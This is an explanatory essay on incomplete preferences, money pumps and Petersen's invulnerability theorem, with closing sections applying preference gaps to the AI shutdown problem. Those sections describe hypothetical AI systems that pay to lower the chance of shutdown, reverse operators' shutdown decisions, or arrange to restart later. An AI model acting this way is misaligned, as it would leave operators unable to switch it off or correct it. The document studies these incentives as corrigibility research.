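A critic of Thornley's, commenting on the same post, objected to letting Nina keep the mushroom when the pepperoni offer is uncertain. If she takes the anchovy and accepts pepperoni whenever it is offered, she ends up with either pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or anchovy, which is no worse. The critic concluded that keeping the mushroom is a dominated strategy.

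Thornley distinguishes two relations between gambles. A state here is one way that chance events could turn out.

- Gamble $L$ statewise dominates gamble $M$ if $L$'s outcome is at least as good as $M$'s in every state and better in at least one.
- $L$ statewise pseudodominates $M$ if, in every state, $L$'s outcome is at least as good as $M$'s or has a gap with it, and it is better in at least one.

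Taking the anchovy only pseudodominates keeping the mushroom, because anchovy isn't at least as good as mushroom. Thornley thinks a capable agent will prefer a gamble that dominates another, but needn't prefer one that only pseudodominates the other, because pseudodominance can be cyclic.

To show this with the pizzas, suppose a bonus adds half a unit to John's and David's utilities and a penalty subtracts half a unit. The same fair coin decides both gambles:

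| Option | Heads | Tails | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | anchovy | anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| First gamble | anchovy with penalty | mushroom with bonus | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mushroom | mushroom | mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Second gamble | mushroom with penalty | anchovy with bonus | 1.5 | 2 |

Each option pseudodominates the one below it, and the second gamble pseudodominates anchovy. For example, anchovy is better than the first gamble on heads, because it has no penalty, and there is a gap between them on tails. An agent that always preferred the pseudodominant option would have circular preferences and face a real money pump. Ranking the options by expected utility produces no such circle. John and David disagree about all four comparisons, so the group has a gap in each.

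Thornley's other example has one person choosing between careers, each with a score for love and a score for money. The person gives love a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and money the rest, and prefers one career to another only if it does better at both ends of this range. Career $A$ scores 0 for love and 10 for money, $A^+$ scores 0 and 11, and $B$ scores 10 and 0. A gamble with a 10% chance of $A^+$ and a 90% chance of $B$ has an expected score of 9 for love and 1.1 for money:

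| Weight on love | $A$ | $A^+$ | $B$ | 10% $A^+$, 90% $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.6 | 4 | 4.26 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | 5.84 |

(Thornley gives the money score as 0.11 in his comment, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) The gamble pseudodominates $A$, yet it scores less than $A$ when love has a weight of 0.4, so the person can reasonably have a gap between them. But if the chance of $A^+$ exceeds 10/13, or about 77%, the gamble scores more than $A$ at both weights, and keeping $A$ is a mistake.

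Even the choice between reasonable standards for gambles is contested. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that can conflict over a single coin toss. Stochastic Dominance requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you like better. Statewise Maximality allows you not to prefer one gamble to another if, however things turn out, you would not prefer its outcome. Suppose one gamble gives mushroom with a bonus on heads and anchovy with a bonus on tails. Another gives plain anchovy on heads and plain mushroom on tails. The first has the same chance of each topping and always adds a bonus, so Stochastic Dominance requires Nina to prefer it. But whichever way the coin lands, she has a gap between the two outcomes, so Statewise Maximality allows her to have no preference between the gambles.

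### A bad way to choose between good plans

Caprice lets Nina choose at random among the plans it doesn't rule out, and this can go wrong if she doesn't also evaluate the random choice. Suppose the chance of a pepperoni offer is 40%, and her gaps reflect John's and David's utilities:

| Plan | Result | By John's utilities | By David's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mushroom | mushroom | 2 | 1 |
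| Take the anchovy and keep it | anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Take the anchovy and swap it if possible | 40% pepperoni, 60% anchovy | 1.8 | 2.6 |

She has a gap between any two of these plans, so Caprice allows all three. It also lets her draw lots, keeping the mushroom with probability 0.4 and otherwise taking the anchovy and keeping it. But the third plan gives her the same 60% chance of anchovy, with a 40% chance of pepperoni instead of mushroom. On both sets of utilities, drawing lots has an expected utility 0.4 lower than the third plan.

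Thornley's critic built a money pump that works like the lottery contract, except that the agent pays beforehand to complete its preferences. The critic later withdrew it after concluding that an agent following Caprice never takes the path the pump relies on. On the critic's revised reading, the agent picks a whole plan that no other plan beats and carries it out, so it can't gain from changing its preferences. The revised reading is right if the agent counts random mixtures of plans as plans and rules out the bad ones.

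If Nina's gaps come from a set of expected utility functions, this repair leaves her with only the efficient plans. By the supporting-line argument, each of these plans maximises some weighted sum of those functions. So whichever plan she picks, we can find a single utility function that it maximises.

### One run or every possible choice?

The critic concluded that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent following Caprice from one with complete preferences, because a utility maximiser could have produced any single sequence of its actions. Thornley disagreed, giving the example of an agent that swaps $A$ for $B$, swaps $B$ back for $A$, and then refuses to swap $A$ for a slightly improved $B$. The critic replied that a utility maximiser who likes $A$ best could do this too, since nothing requires it to avoid unnecessary swaps.

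The disagreement is partly about what "representable" means. The critic wants a utility function that fits what the agent did, and as we saw with the pizza game, one run never rules out such a function. Thornley wants one that also fits what the agent would have done if it had faced other choices.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, takes Thornley's side. In the discussion below the post, Petersen gives an example of why this matters for prediction. If Nina can have mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, she will take either the pepperoni or the anchovy. A utility function that gives pepperoni and anchovy equal utility predicts this correctly. But if the menu then changes to pepperoni, anchovy, and anchovy with a voucher, the function predicts that she will certainly take the anchovy with the voucher, when she may take the pepperoni.

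The critic accepted that gaps are useful for predicting an agent whose preferences we don't fully know, but saw no reason to build an agent with gaps if one with complete preferences could have behaved the same way. The two agents could still respond differently to choices that haven't come up yet, and some designers, such as those of a shutdown mechanism, care about those responses.

### Petersen's theorem

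Petersen set out to prove that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be invulnerable, meaning that it avoids both accepting sure losses and passing up sure gains. He assumes that the agent's preferences meet Suzumura's condition, which is weaker than transitivity and rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that contains a strict preference.

His rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing from a menu that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. We first cross out every option that is worse than another option on the menu. We then cross out any option that is tied with one already crossed out, and repeat until nothing changes. Bradley shows that this always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences meet Suzumura's condition.

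Petersen applies Bradley's test to plans and adds a memory, as Caprice does. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may follow a plan only if it passes the test among the plans still open and no better plan was available earlier. When the agent knows what offers are coming, it finishes with an outcome that passed the test at the start, and every such outcome remains possible.

The result extends to uncertain offers if the agent has finitely many plans, precise probabilities and stable preferences, and values a plan by averaging over what might happen. If the agent makes a new plan at every step, the probability of each event must also be independent of what the agent intends to do afterwards. Petersen drops this condition for agents that work backwards from their final choices, so the theorem also covers cases in which somebody predicts the agent's later choice and sets up the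 options accordingly.

Petersen's proof makes no assumption about the size of the decision tree, so it answers Wentworth's suspicion about hidden zeros in small examples, but only with respect to avoiding dominated plans. It doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour will keep looking incomplete.

### Do past choices gradually close the gaps?

If Nina gives up pepperoni for anchovy, she can never swap the anchovy for mushroom under Caprice. A commenter noticed that each arbitrary choice therefore adds something like a new preference, and asked whether the agent would gradually complete its preferences. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

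Petersen calls this process trammelling, which he defines as repeated choice shrinking the set of permissible options. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the possible offers in advance. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it is only carrying out an arbitrary choice it has already made. If it faces the same choice tomorrow, it may go for the water. Petersen says this part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a formal result.

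He has proofs about unexpected offers in cases without chance events. If the new offers lead only to outcomes that were already available, no gaps close, but new outcomes can close some. Suppose Nina chooses anchovy over pepperoni, and somebody then unexpectedly offers her mushroom. She has to refuse, even though she has a gap between anchovy and mushroom, because she could have had pepperoni, which she prefers to mushroom.

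Petersen can limit how far this goes if the outcomes fall into classes where any two outcomes in the same class are comparable and no two from different classes are. The agent then keeps a free choice between the best outcomes of the different classes, however many offers it has faced. Mushroom and pepperoni form one such class and anchovy another, so Nina keeps her free choice between pepperoni and anchovy. But the guarantee doesn't cover all five of John and David's pizzas, because they don't divide into such classes. Anchovy is comparable with cheese, and cheese with mushroom, but anchovy isn't comparable with mushroom.

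Wentworth thinks Petersen's definition misses the problem, because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at once. Petersen replies that the agent had no preference between the permissible plans when it chose, and would have none if it faced the same choice again. They agree about what the agent does, but Petersen is interested in what it was permitted to do and Wentworth in what it will do after choosing.

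### Why an agent may not care about its gaps

Most agents have a reason to protect their preferences. If Nina prefers pepperoni to mushroom, she won't want anyone to reverse that preference, because she would then choose mushroom, which she now likes less. In his original proposal for using gaps to solve the shutdown problem, Thornley points out that this reasoning doesn't protect a gap. Suppose Nina has a gap between anchovy and mushroom. If she came to prefer anchovy, she would choose it when offered both, and she doesn't now consider that a worse choice.

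So she has no reason to keep the gap or to close it. Caprice even forbids her to pay to close it, since she can choose the anchovy for free. Her gaps could still disappear through an accident or further training, and she wouldn't mind. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He mentions Tim L. Williamson's argument that agents often prefer to keep their gaps, because closing them would lead to other choices that look bad to them now, but a quick version of it didn't convince him. He also suggests training the agent to value its present pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

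### John and David can't simply follow Caprice

Petersen's results concern one agent with one preference relation. He notes that a group of agents is different, and that collusion between its members looks like the first big obstacle to building an agent with gaps out of several agents. Wentworth expects that whenever the members of a committee would trade with each other, a single agent with the same gaps would commit itself to the same behaviour, but he says he has never worked through the mathematics.

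In the sweetening pump, Nina can take the anchovy because she can rely on herself to swap it for pepperoni. John, however, has to rely on David, who would rather keep the anchovy. John is right to refuse the anchovy unless David has given up his veto beforehand. A group therefore already needs a contract to follow Caprice.

John also cares which permissible plan the group picks. Nina has no complaint if an arbitrary choice gives her anchovy instead of pepperoni, but John loses 2. The members have complete preferences of their own, so each has a reason to argue, bargain or spend money to influence a choice that the group regards as arbitrary.

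If John and David pick an efficient plan, no further contract can benefit them both, so in this sense the defence of gaps carries over. But they can't choose freely in each game without risking a loss. Suppose they start two pizza games with cheese, follow David's ranking in the first game and follow John's in the second. Each plan is efficient within its own game, and the two together give John 6.016 and David 6.064. If they had put pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom in both games, John would have got 6.208 and David 6.112. A group that foresees both games therefore does best to use the same weights throughout. It can pick new weights without loss only for a decision it couldn't have planned for.

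### Using gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines this as designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor force the use of the shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise pursue their goals effectively. An agent that prefers running for longer has a reason to disable its off switch, and one that prefers stopping early has a reason to press it. An exactly indifferent agent has neither reason, but a slightly better job to do in the afternoon would make it prefer to keep running, whereas a gap can persist despite such improvements.

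Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines this as having a preference between two histories only if they have the same length. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley argues that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

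Suppose a robot will collect 10 coins if its operators shut it down at noon and 20 if they leave it running until evening, and each is equally likely. For one coin, it can reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 10%. A robot that maximises its expected number of coins pays, because this raises the expected total from 15 to 18. A robot of Thornley's kind compares paying with not paying separately for each shutdown time. Paying leaves it with 9 coins instead of 10 if it is shut down at noon, and 19 instead of 20 if it runs until evening, so it refuses.

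Wentworth models such an agent as a committee of two. One member always prefers that somebody presses the shutdown button and cares how well things go only if they do, while the other is its mirror image. He worries that the two would trade, so that the system causes a shutdown in some situations and prevents it in others. Two equally likely kinds of day show how this could work:

| Kind of day | Coins if shut down at noon | Coins if running until evening | What the operators intend |
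|---|---|---|---|
| Many small jobs | 10 | 11 | leave it running |
| One long project | 1 | 20 | shut it down at noon |

If the robot leaves the button alone, it gets 1 coin when it stops at noon and 11 when it runs until evening. If it reverses both of the operators' decisions, it gets 10 coins when it stops at noon and 20 when it runs until evening. The chance of a noon shutdown is one half either way, so both committee members gain.

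A single agent with the same gaps may also have this incentive. Stochastic Dominance requires it to prefer the reversal. Statewise Maximality allows it to leave the button alone, because on each kind of day it compares histories of different lengths. Thornley's 2025 rule also favours the reversal if we read it as a rule for choosing plans in advance, since the reversal does better at both lengths. The incentive disappears if the agent decides only after it knows what kind of day it is. So committing to plans, which protects an agent with gaps from money pumps, may also give it a reason to interfere with the button.

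A commenter on Petersen's post worried about an AI system that arranges to restart later in better circumstances and then lets people shut it down. This has the same structure as the sweetening pump, with shutdown in place of anchovy. A system following the veto rule would turn the opportunity down, and here we might be glad of that. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements that his own theorem doesn't model. He had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave.

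*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns about them from the person's signals. Every action includes a shutdown instruction, and one condition is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else are independent of each other. The machine can also defer to the person. Unlike Thornley's agent, which has no preference about when it stops, this machine also tries to satisfy the person's preferences about stopping.

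In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Cullen and colleagues also tried to train the pattern that Thornley describes, using deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds. In these small grids, an agent moves from square to square collecting coins, and it can make the game last longer by moving onto a button. The researchers measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length, so longer games don't score higher just because they contain more coins. Neutrality is highest when every possible game length is equally likely.

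The training reward encourages randomness by discounting games of a length that the agent has already chosen. Suppose each earlier game of the same length cuts the reward by a tenth, and the agent always collects every coin it can. Over ten games, always choosing the same length earns about 6.5 times the full reward for one game, while choosing between two lengths with equal probability earns about 8.0 times on average. Cullen and colleagues' agents reached near-optimal Usefulness and Neutrality.

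These scores measure whether an agent randomises between lengths, which is only indirect evidence that it would refuse to give anything up to change the length. When there are two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent still presses the button half the time.
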